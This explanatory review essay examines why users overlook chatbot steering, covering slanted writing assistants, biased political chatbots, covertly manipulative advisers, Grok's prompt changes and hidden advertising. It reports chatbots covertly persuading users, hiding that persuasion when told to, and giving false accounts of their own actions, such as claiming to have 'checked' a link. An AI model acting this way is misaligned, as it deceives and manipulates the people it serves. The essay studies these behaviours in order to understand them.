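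By default, the model tended to follow whatever opinion the writer had already expressed, much as the mirror belief would predict. To prevent this, the researchers inserted a reminder of the chosen opinion just before the writer's latest sentence each time the model made a suggestion. Its suggestions could then support that opinion even when the writer had been arguing against it.

People who wrote a post with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as people who wrote alone. On average, they wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion and took only 11.5 percent whole from the assistant, so they hadn't just let it write the post. In a later survey, 45 percent of those whose assistant favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone.

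The researchers then asked the writers whether the assistant's suggestions had been "reasonable and balanced". Only 10 percent of writers disagreed when the slant matched their own view. When it went against their view, 30 percent disagreed, but more than half still called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Most people in both groups didn't think the assistant had inspired or changed their argument.

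The gap between 10 and 30 percent fits the two-user example, in which a push is easiest to overlook when the answer is close to what the user already thinks. But both figures are rough. The question combined reasonableness and balance, and a suggestion can be reasonable without being balanced. The researchers also asked people about their prior beliefs only after the writing task. Someone the assistant had persuaded might remember having agreed with it all along, so the matching group could include some of the most strongly influenced people.

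*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why people overlook such slants. Its researchers interviewed 19 people as they watched replays of themselves writing with an AI. The participants had moved from searching their memories for ideas to evaluating and building on the AI's ideas. A writer working this way judges suggestions one at a time, and each may be sensible. The slant lies in the arguments the assistant never suggests, and the writer would have to think of them unprompted to notice that they were missing.

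### Different answers to the same neutral question

The mirror belief is harder to defend when the user expresses no view than when a writing assistant has the user's own text to partly reflect. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 American Democrats and Republicans talk with a chatbot about little-known political topics, including covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end by divorce. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, with hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neutral.

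Participants' opinions often moved towards the chatbot's slant. Democrats who talked to the conservative version became more favourable to conservative proposals than those who talked to the neutral one, and Republicans who talked to the liberal version became less favourable to them. About 81 percent of participants began by asking what the topic was, and only about 6 percent ever asked for the chatbot's opinion. If the chatbot had merely reflected its users, its answers would have been much the same in all three groups.

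The slant also affected decisions. Participants played a mayor dividing a budget among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans, and discussed their plan with the chatbot before finalizing it. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot took an average of 5.7 percentage points from education and gave 5.5 more to veterans. Republicans who consulted the liberal one took 6.6 points from public safety and gave 5 more to education. In this task, nearly half the participants did ask the chatbot for its opinion.

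Even the neutral version seems to have steered people. On topics that liberals usually support, it moved members of both parties so far in the liberal direction that the liberal version had no further effect. This surprised the researchers, who had set the chatbot up to be neutral, so a participant who saw only one conversation had little chance of noticing the shift.

Fisher and colleagues found that participants who recognised their chatbot's slant were influenced by it no less than those who didn't. People who said they knew more about AI moved slightly less towards the slant. Neither result establishes causation, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to notice the slant or to know about AI. For instance, people who disagree with a slant notice it more easily and also have more room to move towards it. Still, the first result is a reason not to assume that people who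 notice steering are safe from it.

### Noticing without resisting

People may also notice a push, dislike it and accept it anyway. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs about their political opinions with and without AI. More than 11,000 readers then judged the writers without knowing which paragraphs had involved AI. Writers seemed more opinionated, competent, positive and socially privileged when they had used AI.

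The writers objected to many of these distortions but preferred the AI-assisted text even after the researchers had made them aware of the distortions. The researchers also used the data to train reward models, which score a model's answers, to favour text with fewer of the distortions people objected to. This worked, but users then accepted the text less often. A developer who looked only at users' choices would therefore have kept the distortions.

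More insistent warnings can help. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot that secretly pursued a harmful aim. If someone asked about managing money, for example, it might nudge them towards risky decisions. About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. After the chatbot's third reply, the others saw a notice that it could be manipulative. Labels then marked each manipulative reply, and users could click to see the manipulative phrase, the tactic and the aim it might serve.

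Before and after the conversation, participants rated their belief in a statement related to the chatbot's aim on a scale from 0 to 100. Those without warnings moved an average of 15.3 points in the direction the chatbot was pushing, compared with 3.3 points for those with warnings.

People who saw no warnings had some inkling that the advice was one-sided, rating its bias 4.3 out of 7, just above the middle of the scale. But on average they thought the chatbot had good intentions. When the researchers revealed its real aim, the people who saw no warnings more often treated this as news in their comments, while those who had seen warnings more often said it confirmed a suspicion.

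The researchers made the chatbot's manipulation harder to notice after people in a trial of an earlier version recognised it for themselves and had little use for the labels. Still, some people in that trial had sensed more than they could explain. One said the labels had given a name to "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how", which is close to what half of Day's users described.

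The warnings did not lead many people to confront the chatbot about its motives. In the group that received them, 28.4 percent of messages disputed what the chatbot had said, and only 4.6 percent challenged its motives for saying it. These figures include messages sent before the warning appeared, roughly three of each person's eight. Even if every challenge to the chatbot's motives came after the warning, such challenges would make up only about 7 percent of the later messages.

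Users may not need to identify a chatbot's motive to protect themselves from steering. People who more often disputed the content tended to move less towards the chatbot's aim, but challenging its motives was not reliably associated with which way people moved. Smith and colleagues treat these patterns as exploratory, since people who were already sceptical may simply have argued more.

Commercial chatbots could not easily provide labels like these, because the labels relied on the experimental chatbot choosing its tactic before writing each reply and the interface displaying that choice. The researchers had first tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of them independently labelled the same 100 replies, and their agreement ranged from 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model doing the same task agreed with them barely more than chance.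 The researchers often disagreed about which tactic a reply used, even though they had a list of the possible tactics and knew the chatbot was manipulative.

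## Why hidden developer objectives are hard to see from one conversation

A student may notice that an electronics shop's chatbot keeps recommending one brand of laptop and still not know why. The shop may earn more on that brand, or the manufacturer may have paid for the recommendations. The model's training data may also have included more about that brand than about its rivals, or the student may have seen the brand repeated by chance. Only the first two explanations involve an undisclosed aim, but the student would see the same messages in all four cases.

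People often settle on an innocent explanation for what a chatbot says. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that slipped advertisements into its answers. One participant noticed that it mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn, but assumed it had named them because they were popular and trustworthy.

That was a reasonable guess. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) cites research showing that language models tend to recommend items overrepresented in their training data. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) measured a similar advantage for established brands, and found that rivals could overcome it by describing their products in authoritative language, including made-up clinical evidence. So even a seller with no connection to the shop or the developer can influence what a chatbot recommends.

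### Where an undisclosed aim can sit

A developer could plant an aim in the training text, for example by adding thousands of favourable articles about one product. There appears to be no publicly documented case of a major developer doing this. But ordinary training text already favours some brands, so a planted preference would be hard to tell from an accidental one.

Developers can also give a model an aim through post-training. The clearest case is DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, whose developer built some of its political censorship into the weights. Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a less clear case. *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions* reports that users found it looked up Musk's posts before answering political questions and then sided with him. The developer Jeremy Howard and others got the same result in new chats, which suggested that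 the cause was either post-training or hidden instructions, but they couldn't tell which. xAI then appears to have stopped the behaviour by changing the system prompt, but that doesn't settle where it came from, because an instruction can suppress a habit the model learned in training.

For a few hours in May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide", a conspiracy theory about the killing of white people, in replies on the social network X. One of these conversations began with a baseball podcast asking about a player's statistics. xAI, the company that develops Grok, said an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", as quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025).

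The statement links the answers to an instruction but doesn't show whose aim it served. xAI said the change violated its policies, and the passage 404 Media quotes does not name the person responsible. 404 Media summed up the episode by calling language models "reflections of the people who program them". If xAI's account is right, Grok's answers reflected someone with access to its prompt, not the company as a whole.

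There seems to be no confirmed case of a developer secretly taking money to change a major chatbot's answers. But developers do have business deals that affect what their chatbots can draw on. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) mentions OpenAI's and Google's agreements for real-time access to Reddit, and OpenAI's partnership with the publisher Axel Springer. These deals are public, but a user reading a product recommendation has no particular reason to think of them.

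### How reporters traced Grok's political shift

Grok's conduct in May 2025 was so strange that anyone could see something was wrong, but changes in its political answers were much harder to notice. WBUR (2025) describes a user who asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization. Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk was displeased and promised to fix the answer by morning. Grok's new answer was "low fertility rates", a concern of Musk's.

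This resembles the case of the shop that rewrites its chatbot's instructions overnight. But someone who asked only after the fix would have seen one confident answer and had nothing to compare it with.

According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, New York Times reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. In the results quoted by FlowingData (2025), xAI's updates had by 11 July 2025 moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

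A user who asked Grok only about abortion might have concluded that xAI was pushing its users leftwards. Something had moved the answer, but xAI wasn't trying to push users that way. Musk had complained publicly that Grok was too "woke", and the changes to its prompt didn't always have the effect he wanted.

### How many recommendations one user would need

Suppose a fair chatbot would recommend brand A half the time, and the shop's chatbot recommends it 60 percent of the time. Suppose the student starts out thinking there is a 1 percent chance of such a tilt, or odds of 1 to 99.

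Each recommendation changes these odds. A tilted chatbot picks brand A with probability 0.6 and a fair one with probability 0.5, so every pick of A multiplies the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2. Every other pick multiplies them by 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. After *a* picks of brand A and *b* other picks:

odds of a tilt = (1 ÷ 99) × 1.2^*a* × 0.8^*b*

Because the picks of other brands cancel most of the effect of the picks of A, the odds rise slowly. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and shows how slowly. If the chatbot really is tilted, the average gain per recommendation is:

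0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.109 − 0.089 = 0.020

To go from odds of 1 to 99 to even odds, the student's log odds must rise by ln 99, or about 4.595. At 0.02014 per recommendation, that takes about 228 recommendations. The table shows a student who sees brand A 60 percent of the time, rounded to the nearest whole pick.

| Recommendations seen | Picks of brand A | Student's estimate that the chatbot is tilted |
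|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 percent |
| 10 | 6 | 1.2 percent |
| 100 | 60 | 7 percent |
| 228 | 137 | About 50 percent |
| 456 | 274 | About 99 percent |

Luck also matters a lot. After 228 recommendations, one student could easily be at 5 percent and another at 95 percent. A student who got one laptop recommendation a week would need more than four years to reach 228, and would have to keep an accurate count.

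A student who is certain that the chatbot only reflects its users gives the tilt a probability of zero. Zero multiplied by 1.2 is still zero, so no number of recommendations can change the student's mind. Few people are that certain. Someone who gave the tilt one chance in a million would reach even odds after about 686 recommendations, three times as many as the student who started at 1 percent.

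But the mirror belief can also keep the evidence from persuading someone who is open to changing their mind. The factors of 1.2 and 0.8 come from comparing a tilted chatbot with one that picks brand A half the time. A believer might instead think, "I must sound like someone who wants brand A." If that explanation also predicts brand A 60 percent of the time, each brand A pick multiplies the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.6, which is 1. The student could see a thousand recommendations, notice the pattern and remain as doubtful about the shop as before.

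### What many users' records can show

Someone with access to many users' records could find the tilt quickly. If 1,000 students each contributed one recommendation and 600 were for brand A, the odds of a tilt would go from 99 to 1 against to more than five million to one in favour. Pooling the records also weakens the believer's explanation, because a thousand students are unlikely to have all hinted at the same brand.

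It doesn't rule out the other innocent explanation, that brand A appeared more often in the model's training data. Such a model would produce the same 600 recommendations as one that a manufacturer had paid for. To tell them apart, an investigator would need other evidence, such as the system prompt, a contract or a sudden change in the answers. The calculation also assumes that brand A deserves exactly half of the recommendations, and in a real market nobody knows what the fair share is.

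Real recommendations also vary a lot from one request to the next. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues took 117 shopping questions that people had asked chatbots and submitted each three times to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The recommended products often changed between repetitions. For 27 to 40 percent of the questions, depending on the system, at least one answer called a product the best and at least one did not.

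The wording of an answer can hide this variation. Among answers that recommended a product, 79 percent of ChatGPT's used first-person preference wording, such as "my pick right now is", compared with 7 percent of Gemini's and 2 percent of AI Overviews'. A reader could easily mistake such a pick for a settled opinion, even though the same question might produce a different pick two hours later.

### Advertising woven into answers

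In theory, a careful user needs hundreds of recommendations to detect a mild bias. Advertising experiments show what people notice when the bias is much stronger. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, expecting to receive it afterwards. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

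Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models of the time. Depending on the group, the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, tried to persuade people to choose them, did so under a warning and "Sponsored" labels, or did so while hiding the persuasion.

Afterwards, the researchers asked whether participants had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed nothing.

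| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4 percent | 2.9 percent |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8 percent | 3.6 percent |
| Chatbot that persuaded | 61.2 percent | 17.9 percent |
| Chatbot that persuaded, with warning and labels | 55.5 percent | 35.1 percent |
| Chatbot that persuaded and hid it | 40.7 percent | 9.5 percent |

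By chance alone, about 20 percent of people would have chosen a sponsored book. Persuasion tripled that figure, yet only 22.3 percent of the people in that group reported noticing any bias. When the chatbot hid its intent, 14.6 percent did. Those who noticed were usually right about which books it had promoted (80.1 percent and 68.0 percent, respectively). Most people, however, didn't notice that the chatbot was promoting anything, even though the question suggested that it might have been.

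The chatbots' methods help explain why their promotion was hard to notice. They praised the sponsored books, but people's choice of a sponsored book was most strongly linked to two other tactics, adding warnings about the other books and describing those books flatly. To notice the flat descriptions, a reader would have to wonder why they were so dull. By contrast, nearly all the participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* recognised brand promotion, but they saw it beside a neutral answer.

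People also had little reason to regret their choice. When the researchers offered a dollar instead of the book, participants in the persuasion groups kept the book about as often as everyone else. But choosing a novel is low-stakes, and people might examine a recommendation for a laptop or a pension more carefully. The experiment also covered only one session, so it can't show whether people would grow suspicious over months of use.

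Tang and colleagues tested advertising in more varied tasks. Their 179 participants spent about half an hour using a chatbot for tasks such as writing a story, planning meals and drafting a cover letter. For some, the chatbot inferred their interests from the conversation and worked a relevant product into its answers, on average almost eight times per conversation. When an answer contained an advertisement, some of these participants also saw a small "Sponsored" link under it.

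Between 67 and 88 percent of participants in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it, and hardly anyone clicked on it. The GPT-4o version with unlabelled advertisements scored higher for credibility than the version without advertisements, partly because some people mistook the product links for references. Each group had only about 30 people, so the comparisons between groups are rough.

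One participant who did recognise the advertising said it was fairly obvious "because most LLMs do not do that". This person was comparing the chatbot with others they had used, much as the Times compared versions of Grok. This comparison will stop working if most chatbots start putting advertising in their answers.

### Advertising in chatbots in late 2026

The advertising that major companies have announced so far is mostly labelled and separate from the answer. In January 2026, OpenAI said it would test ads in the United States. Goldman (2026) reported that these would appear at the bottom of answers for free users and subscribers to the $8-a-month Go plan. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, the ads were available in 89 countries by 21 October, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by then.

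An overview by the advertising vendor Lapis (2026) lists Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews as also selling advertisements on 23 October. It lists the Gemini app, Claude, Meta AI and Perplexity as having none. Perplexity had tried advertising and dropped it.

Newer formats bring advertising closer to the conversation. Schoon (2026) reports in *ChatGPT is adding new ads* that OpenAI is testing advertisements that appear while a user waits for an answer. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announces a test of "Sponsored Agents", chatbots that represent a business and talk with users who click on its advertisement. A user who clicks knows who the sponsor is but, as with the electronics shop's chatbot, may not know what the business has instructed the agent to say.

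None of this is evidence that ChatGPT's own answers favour advertisers. The experiments tested something more intrusive than what these companies say they sell. But users can't tell from a visible advertisement whether the answer above it is neutral, and some may take the advertisement's label as a sign that the rest of the page is free of commercial influence.

### Asking the chatbot about its aims

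A suspicious user might ask the chatbot about its advertising, as roughly 18 of Tang and colleagues' participants did. When one asked whether it was being paid to advertise, it said no. The participant later complained that it had lied by telling them "a technically true thing". The denial was literally true because the researchers had only simulated the sponsors, but it didn't help someone who wanted to know why the products kept appearing.

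A confession can be just as unhelpful. *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025), a master's thesis in linguistics, analyses conversations in which people confronted ChatGPT about its errors. After receiving a series of broken links, one user asked, "Are these fake websites you made?" ChatGPT replied "You got me there!" and apologised for misleading the user. The reply made an ordinary error look like a deliberate trick, and the user ended the conversation with a complaint about ChatGPT's behaviour.

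Another user asked whether a wrong asteroid number was a hallucination. ChatGPT denied it and blamed an error in "the information provided", then admitted when questioned further that the information had no specific source. When a third user complained about a bad link, ChatGPT replied that the link might have changed since it "last checked", although ChatGPT had never checked the link.

When a user asks a chatbot to explain an earlier answer, it produces the kind of explanation the question calls for, but it has no memory of why it gave that answer. Erdal calls this "performative accountability". The chatbot tends to confess when users accuse it and make excuses when they complain. The mirror belief is nearly right on this one subject, because a chatbot's account of its own motives can reflect the user's suspicions more than it reflects the system.

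Erdal examined excerpts from only six conversations, all with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are long out of date. The user who got the confession had told ChatGPT at the start to make up answers when it didn't know them. Newer models may describe themselves more accurately, but a more capable model may also be better at following an instruction to keep an aim secret. In the book experiment, telling the models to hide their persuasion roughly halved the detection score.

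A chatbot's denial that it has a favourite brand is only weak evidence that it is fair. Suppose a fair chatbot denies having a favourite 99 percent of the time, and a tilted one told to keep quiet denies it 95 percent of the time. A denial then multiplies the odds of a tilt by 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.96. A single recommendation of another brand multiplies them by 0.8, so it is much stronger evidence that the chatbot is fair.

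Users may get better answers by asking for a comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models that had a reason to favour sponsored options, and found that a user request for such a table, about thirty tokens long, removed the effect in all of them. The request could work even if the user didn't know there was a sponsor, although the paper treats harmful sponsored products as an exception that still needs policymakers' attention. The tests didn't involve human users, so they don't show how many would think to ask.

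### Users who already suspect the company

One objection to the worry about hidden objectives is that people already suspect them. The Reddit users who called sycophancy a business decision suspected OpenAI of putting profit first. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people in which 56.3 percent expected advertisements in chatbot answers within a year and 12.5 percent did not. Most found such advertisements unacceptable, and many worried about hidden advertising.

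Such suspicion does help, because it keeps a user from ruling out a hidden objective at the start and reduces the evidence needed to find one likely. A student who initially gives the tilt towards brand A a 10 percent chance needs about 109 recommendations to reach even odds, less than half as many as the student who starts at 1 percent.

But people who distrust companies in general rarely suspect a particular tilt. Suppose a student is 50 percent sure that the shop's chatbot has a hidden aim, and can think of twenty equally likely ones, including favouring brand A, selling warranties, clearing old stock and keeping customers chatting. The student then thinks there is only a 2.5 percent chance that the chatbot favours brand A. If the other aims wouldn't affect how often brand A comes up, this student needs about 182 recommendations, only 46 fewer than the original 228, despite being very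 suspicious of the shop.

A suspicious user will also raise false alarms. A student who calls a chatbot biased if it picks brand A at least seven times out of ten would catch the tilted chatbot only 38 percent of the time, and would wrongly accuse a fair one 17 percent of the time. With a lower threshold, the student would catch more tilted chatbots but also accuse more fair ones.

One respondent in the April 2025 survey seems to have understood that expecting hidden advertisements is different from spotting them, writing that "due to our trust in AI, we often fail to notice their existence". The book experiment supports this distinction. Participants who received the warning and labels knew that the chatbot would promote certain books, far more definitely than someone with a general distrust of companies would. Even so, their average detection score was only 35.1 percent, and more than half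 chose a sponsored book.

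## Whether beliefs about chatbots change trust and reliance

In the book experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels helped people notice the promotion more than they changed which books people chose. But the labels were about particular books. Correcting the mirror belief would mean changing what people think a chatbot is, and no researchers appear to have tried that.

Several teams have changed people's related beliefs, such as whether a chatbot is a machine or a companion, and whether it means well. Some asked only whether people trusted the chatbot more or less afterwards, not whether they got better at telling its good answers from its bad ones.

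### Machines, tools and companions

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 470 American adults who had no special knowledge of AI. In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned them to watch one of three videos about language models, each under five minutes long, or no video. One video explained how the models produce text, one explained which tasks they are good for, and one presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. All three had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion.

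Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or having intentions. Those who had seen the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. They gave higher ratings for thinking (5.00 against 4.47) and emotion (2.15 against 1.62). The machine and tool videos had no clear effect on these ratings, perhaps because most people already thought models feel almost nothing.

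People who saw the companion video trusted the models' output least, averaging 4.31 out of 7. The average was 4.77 among people who saw the tool video, and the other two groups fell in between. So people can attribute more of a mind to a chatbot and still trust its answers less.

In August 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. Each person answered eight difficult two-choice factual questions, reading a reply from a fictitious model called Theta before each answer. Half of Theta's replies were right. Independently of that, half contradicted themselves. One reply said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, and then that diving there is completely banned.

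Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75 percent of the time, and which video they had watched made no significant difference. They agreed with 70.7 percent of its right answers and 79.7 percent of its wrong ones. The gap may be due to chance, but participants clearly couldn't tell which answers were right. The researchers had chosen questions that few people could answer from memory.

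Agreement fell from 85 percent for consistent replies to 62 percent for contradictory ones. The drop was larger among people who had watched the machine video, from 87 to 57 percent. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of a model as a machine may help people stay vigilant.

This is the most encouraging result in the experiment, but the extra vigilance didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because Theta's contradictory replies were right as often as its consistent ones. In ordinary use, a contradiction probably is a sign of error. But watching for contradictions won't reliably expose flattery or steering, since a chatbot can praise a bad plan or favour one brand without contradicting itself.

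### A chatbot described as caring or manipulative

*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues, 2023) describes an older experiment that changed what people believed about a chatbot's motives. The researchers asked 310 people to try a mental-health chatbot and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, they told some participants that the chatbot had no motives, some that it cared about them, and some that it was manipulative. The last group heard that it would act nice merely to sell a service, according to Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot Influence What It Says*.

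The description did not depend on which chatbot people got. About half of each group talked to one based on GPT-3, a language model far weaker than today's, and the rest talked to a version of ELIZA, the rule-based program from the 1960s. The table gives average ratings from the paper's supplementary data, on a seven-point scale.

| What participants had heard | GPT-3: trustworthy | GPT-3: effective advice | ELIZA: trustworthy | ELIZA: effective advice |
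|---|---|---|---|---|
| It cares about you | 5.13 | 4.52 | 1.83 | 1.26 |
| It has no motives | 4.59 | 3.65 | 1.88 | 1.24 |
| It is manipulative | 3.81 | 3.58 | 2.02 | 1.09 |

People's ratings of GPT-3 followed the description they had heard. Everyone thought ELIZA was terrible, and differences in its ratings between descriptions were too small to distinguish from chance. The choice of chatbot affected trust more than the description did. Trust in GPT-3 varied by about 1.3 points depending on the description, while the average gap between GPT-3 and ELIZA was about 2.6 points.

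MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88 percent of people told that a chatbot was caring believed it, compared with 44 percent of those told that it was manipulative. Liu, one of the researchers, suggested that the negative description had mainly prompted people to form their own opinion.

The researchers also used software to score how positive or negative each message was. Among GPT-3 users who thought the chatbot was manipulative, their messages and the chatbot's became more negative over the course of the conversation. Among those who thought it was caring, the chatbot's messages became slightly more positive on one of the two scoring methods. Nothing similar happened with ELIZA.

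Pataranutaporn told Scientific American that "AI is a mirror", and the experiment partly supports him. People with different expectations of the same program had different conversations with it. GPT-3 worked by continuing the text so far, so a negative message made a negative reply more likely. But ELIZA's replies didn't reflect people's mood, even though it repeated their words back to them. So how much a chatbot reflects its users depends on its design, as GPT-4o's updates also showed.

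The drift was also small. For people who thought GPT-3 was manipulative, it was about 0.1 points over 50 messages, on a scale from −1 to 1. The chatbot's messages may have grown warmer for people who thought it was caring, but those people's own messages did not, so it's hard to attribute the change to growing warmth on their side.

Another problem is that the drift figures don't show the direction of cause and effect. They group people by the motive they attributed to the chatbot after the conversation, and someone whose conversation had gone badly might have decided for that reason that the chatbot was manipulative. The ratings in the table don't have this problem because they compare groups that the researchers had assigned at random, so the descriptions must have caused the differences.

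### How a belief can produce its own evidence

If the drift works as the researchers think, a user's belief can create the evidence that seems to confirm it. Suppose a user thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be manipulative or caring, and expects a manipulative chatbot to reply coldly 60 percent of the time and a caring chatbot to do so 30 percent of the time. Each cold reply doubles the odds that the chatbot is manipulative, and each warm reply multiplies them by 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.57.

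Now suppose that the user, being wary, writes coldly, and that this chatbot answers cold messages coldly 60 percent of the time whatever its makers intended. After ten typical replies, six cold and four warm, the odds are:

2^6 × (0.4 ÷ 0.7)^4 ≈ 6.8

The user is now 87 percent sure that the chatbot is manipulative, based on evidence unrelated to its motives. A trusting user who writes warmly could become just as sure that the chatbot cares.

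Both users have forgotten their own part in the conversation, and the mirror belief would help them here. Someone who blamed the cold replies on their own tone would correctly stay at 50 percent, but they would also blame their tone for a reply that really came from a hidden instruction.

The mirror belief may also produce its own evidence. Someone who thinks only their input matters has good reason to fill each message with their views, preferences and mood. That gives the chatbot more to reflect, so its answers sound more like the user. A bare question, such as which laptop has the best battery, would show more of what the chatbot adds by itself, but a believer has less reason to ask one. Nobody seems to have checked whether believers write this way.

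### Human-like descriptions and stated trust

Descriptions don't always affect trust. In *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) surveyed 954 people, mostly in South Africa and the United Kingdom, about eight pairs of fictional products, including recommendation systems and online health diagnostics. In each pair, the researchers randomly chose one product to describe in human-like terms, for example as something that knows or decides, and described the other in plain technical terms. Participants then chose which product they would trust more, which they thought would give better output, or both.

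Overall, people were no more likely to choose a product when its description was human-like. The kind of product seemed to matter more than the wording, and age was the only personal characteristic linked to a preference for either style.

This doesn't contradict the mental-health experiment. Inie and colleagues changed the wording of short product pitches, while Pataranutaporn and colleagues told people whether the chatbot meant them well. Participants in the mental-health experiment also talked to the chatbot for up to half an hour, so a first impression had time to grow. Inie's participants had to choose one product from each pair even if they trusted neither, and some said they had picked the lesser of two evils.

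Stated trust can also differ from what people do with an answer. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) had 410 Americans guess which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each guess, participants saw an answer presented as ChatGPT's and could change their own. The answers actually came from people who had taken an earlier test.

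People who thought ChatGPT might be conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they were no more likely to take its advice. Those who rated its intelligence highly, including its memory and reasoning, took its advice considerably more often. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't try to change anyone's beliefs. The mirror belief is about what a chatbot contributes, not whether it has feelings, so it should affect reliance mainly if it makes people think the chatbot knows nothing.

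Taking more advice didn't help the group as a whole. Participants switched in 58 percent of the cases where they and the adviser disagreed, yet they were right about 63 percent of the time both before and after seeing the advice. The advice was no better than their own guesses, and they couldn't tell when to take it.

People may even report less trust in a more accurate chatbot. In Naveed and Fain's study, they trusted the most accurate persona less than the ordinary chatbot. In the American survey of metaphors, people who compared AI to a mirror also reported slightly lower trust, but we can't tell from that figure whether they judged individual answers any better.

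### Too little credit and too little caution

Someone who believes that a chatbot only returns what they put in should expect it to know no more than they do and to have no preferences of its own. They will therefore underestimate it when it knows more than they do, and they won't be wary enough when it has a slant.

Suppose a student asks the electronics shop's chatbot 100 questions about specifications, such as whether a laptop can run a particular program, and 100 about which of two laptops would suit them better. The chatbot answers 90 of the specification questions correctly, but only 40 of the recommendation questions because of the shop's hidden instructions. The student alone would get 60 of each right.

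| What the student does | Specifications right | Recommendations right | Total out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses their own judgement | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Follows the chatbot half the time, at random | 75 | 50 | 125 |
| Always follows the chatbot | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| Follows it on specifications only | 90 | 60 | 150 |

A student who thinks the chatbot only gives back their own knowledge should expect it to be right 60 percent of the time on everything. That is 30 points too low for specifications and 20 points too high for recommendations. But the chatbot's average across all 200 questions is 65 percent, so this student would look well calibrated on a questionnaire that measured only overall trust.

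Changing the student's general level of trust would achieve little. The student would get ten more answers right by always relying on the chatbot than by never relying on it, and another twenty by learning which questions to trust it with.

People who hold the mirror belief may be less consistent than this. A student can call a chatbot a mirror and still use it to look up a processor speed. The belief may then affect only questions of taste and opinion, where there is no correct answer to show that the chatbot is wrong. In that case, the lack of caution would be the greater problem.

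### Following less or choosing better

To find out whether an intervention makes people more discerning, researchers have to measure the two errors separately. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer logic questions from a law-school entrance test and estimate how many beans were in a jar. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers counted only cases where the advice differed from the first answer, since nobody can tell whether a person who already agreed was relying on it. They then calculated:

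appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice taken ÷ share of bad advice taken

A ratio of 1 means that the person was equally likely to take good and bad advice. Suppose someone takes 60 percent of good advice and 30 percent of bad advice, for a ratio of 2. If a warning reduces these figures to 40 and 20 percent, the person follows less bad advice but also rejects more good advice, and the ratio is still 2.

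The researchers tested three changes to the advice. One added a reminder to verify it, one highlighted words the model was unsure of, and one left out the final answer so that people had to work it out. On the logic questions, highlighting uncertain words and leaving out the answer both reduced reliance on bad advice, but people also seemed to rely less on good advice. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio. None of the three did so on the jars. In some conditions, people gained more confidence after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one.

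Appropriate reliance can appear to improve just because people follow the AI more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants made appropriate decisions 61.8 percent of the time with a basic display of the AI's advice and 66.9 percent with the most detailed one. But the detailed display only made them follow the advice more often, which helped because the advice was right 75 percent of the time. Across all displays, they rejected about 28 percent of correct advice and 39 percent of incorrect advice. If the AI had usually been wrong, the same increase in reliance would have lowered their score.

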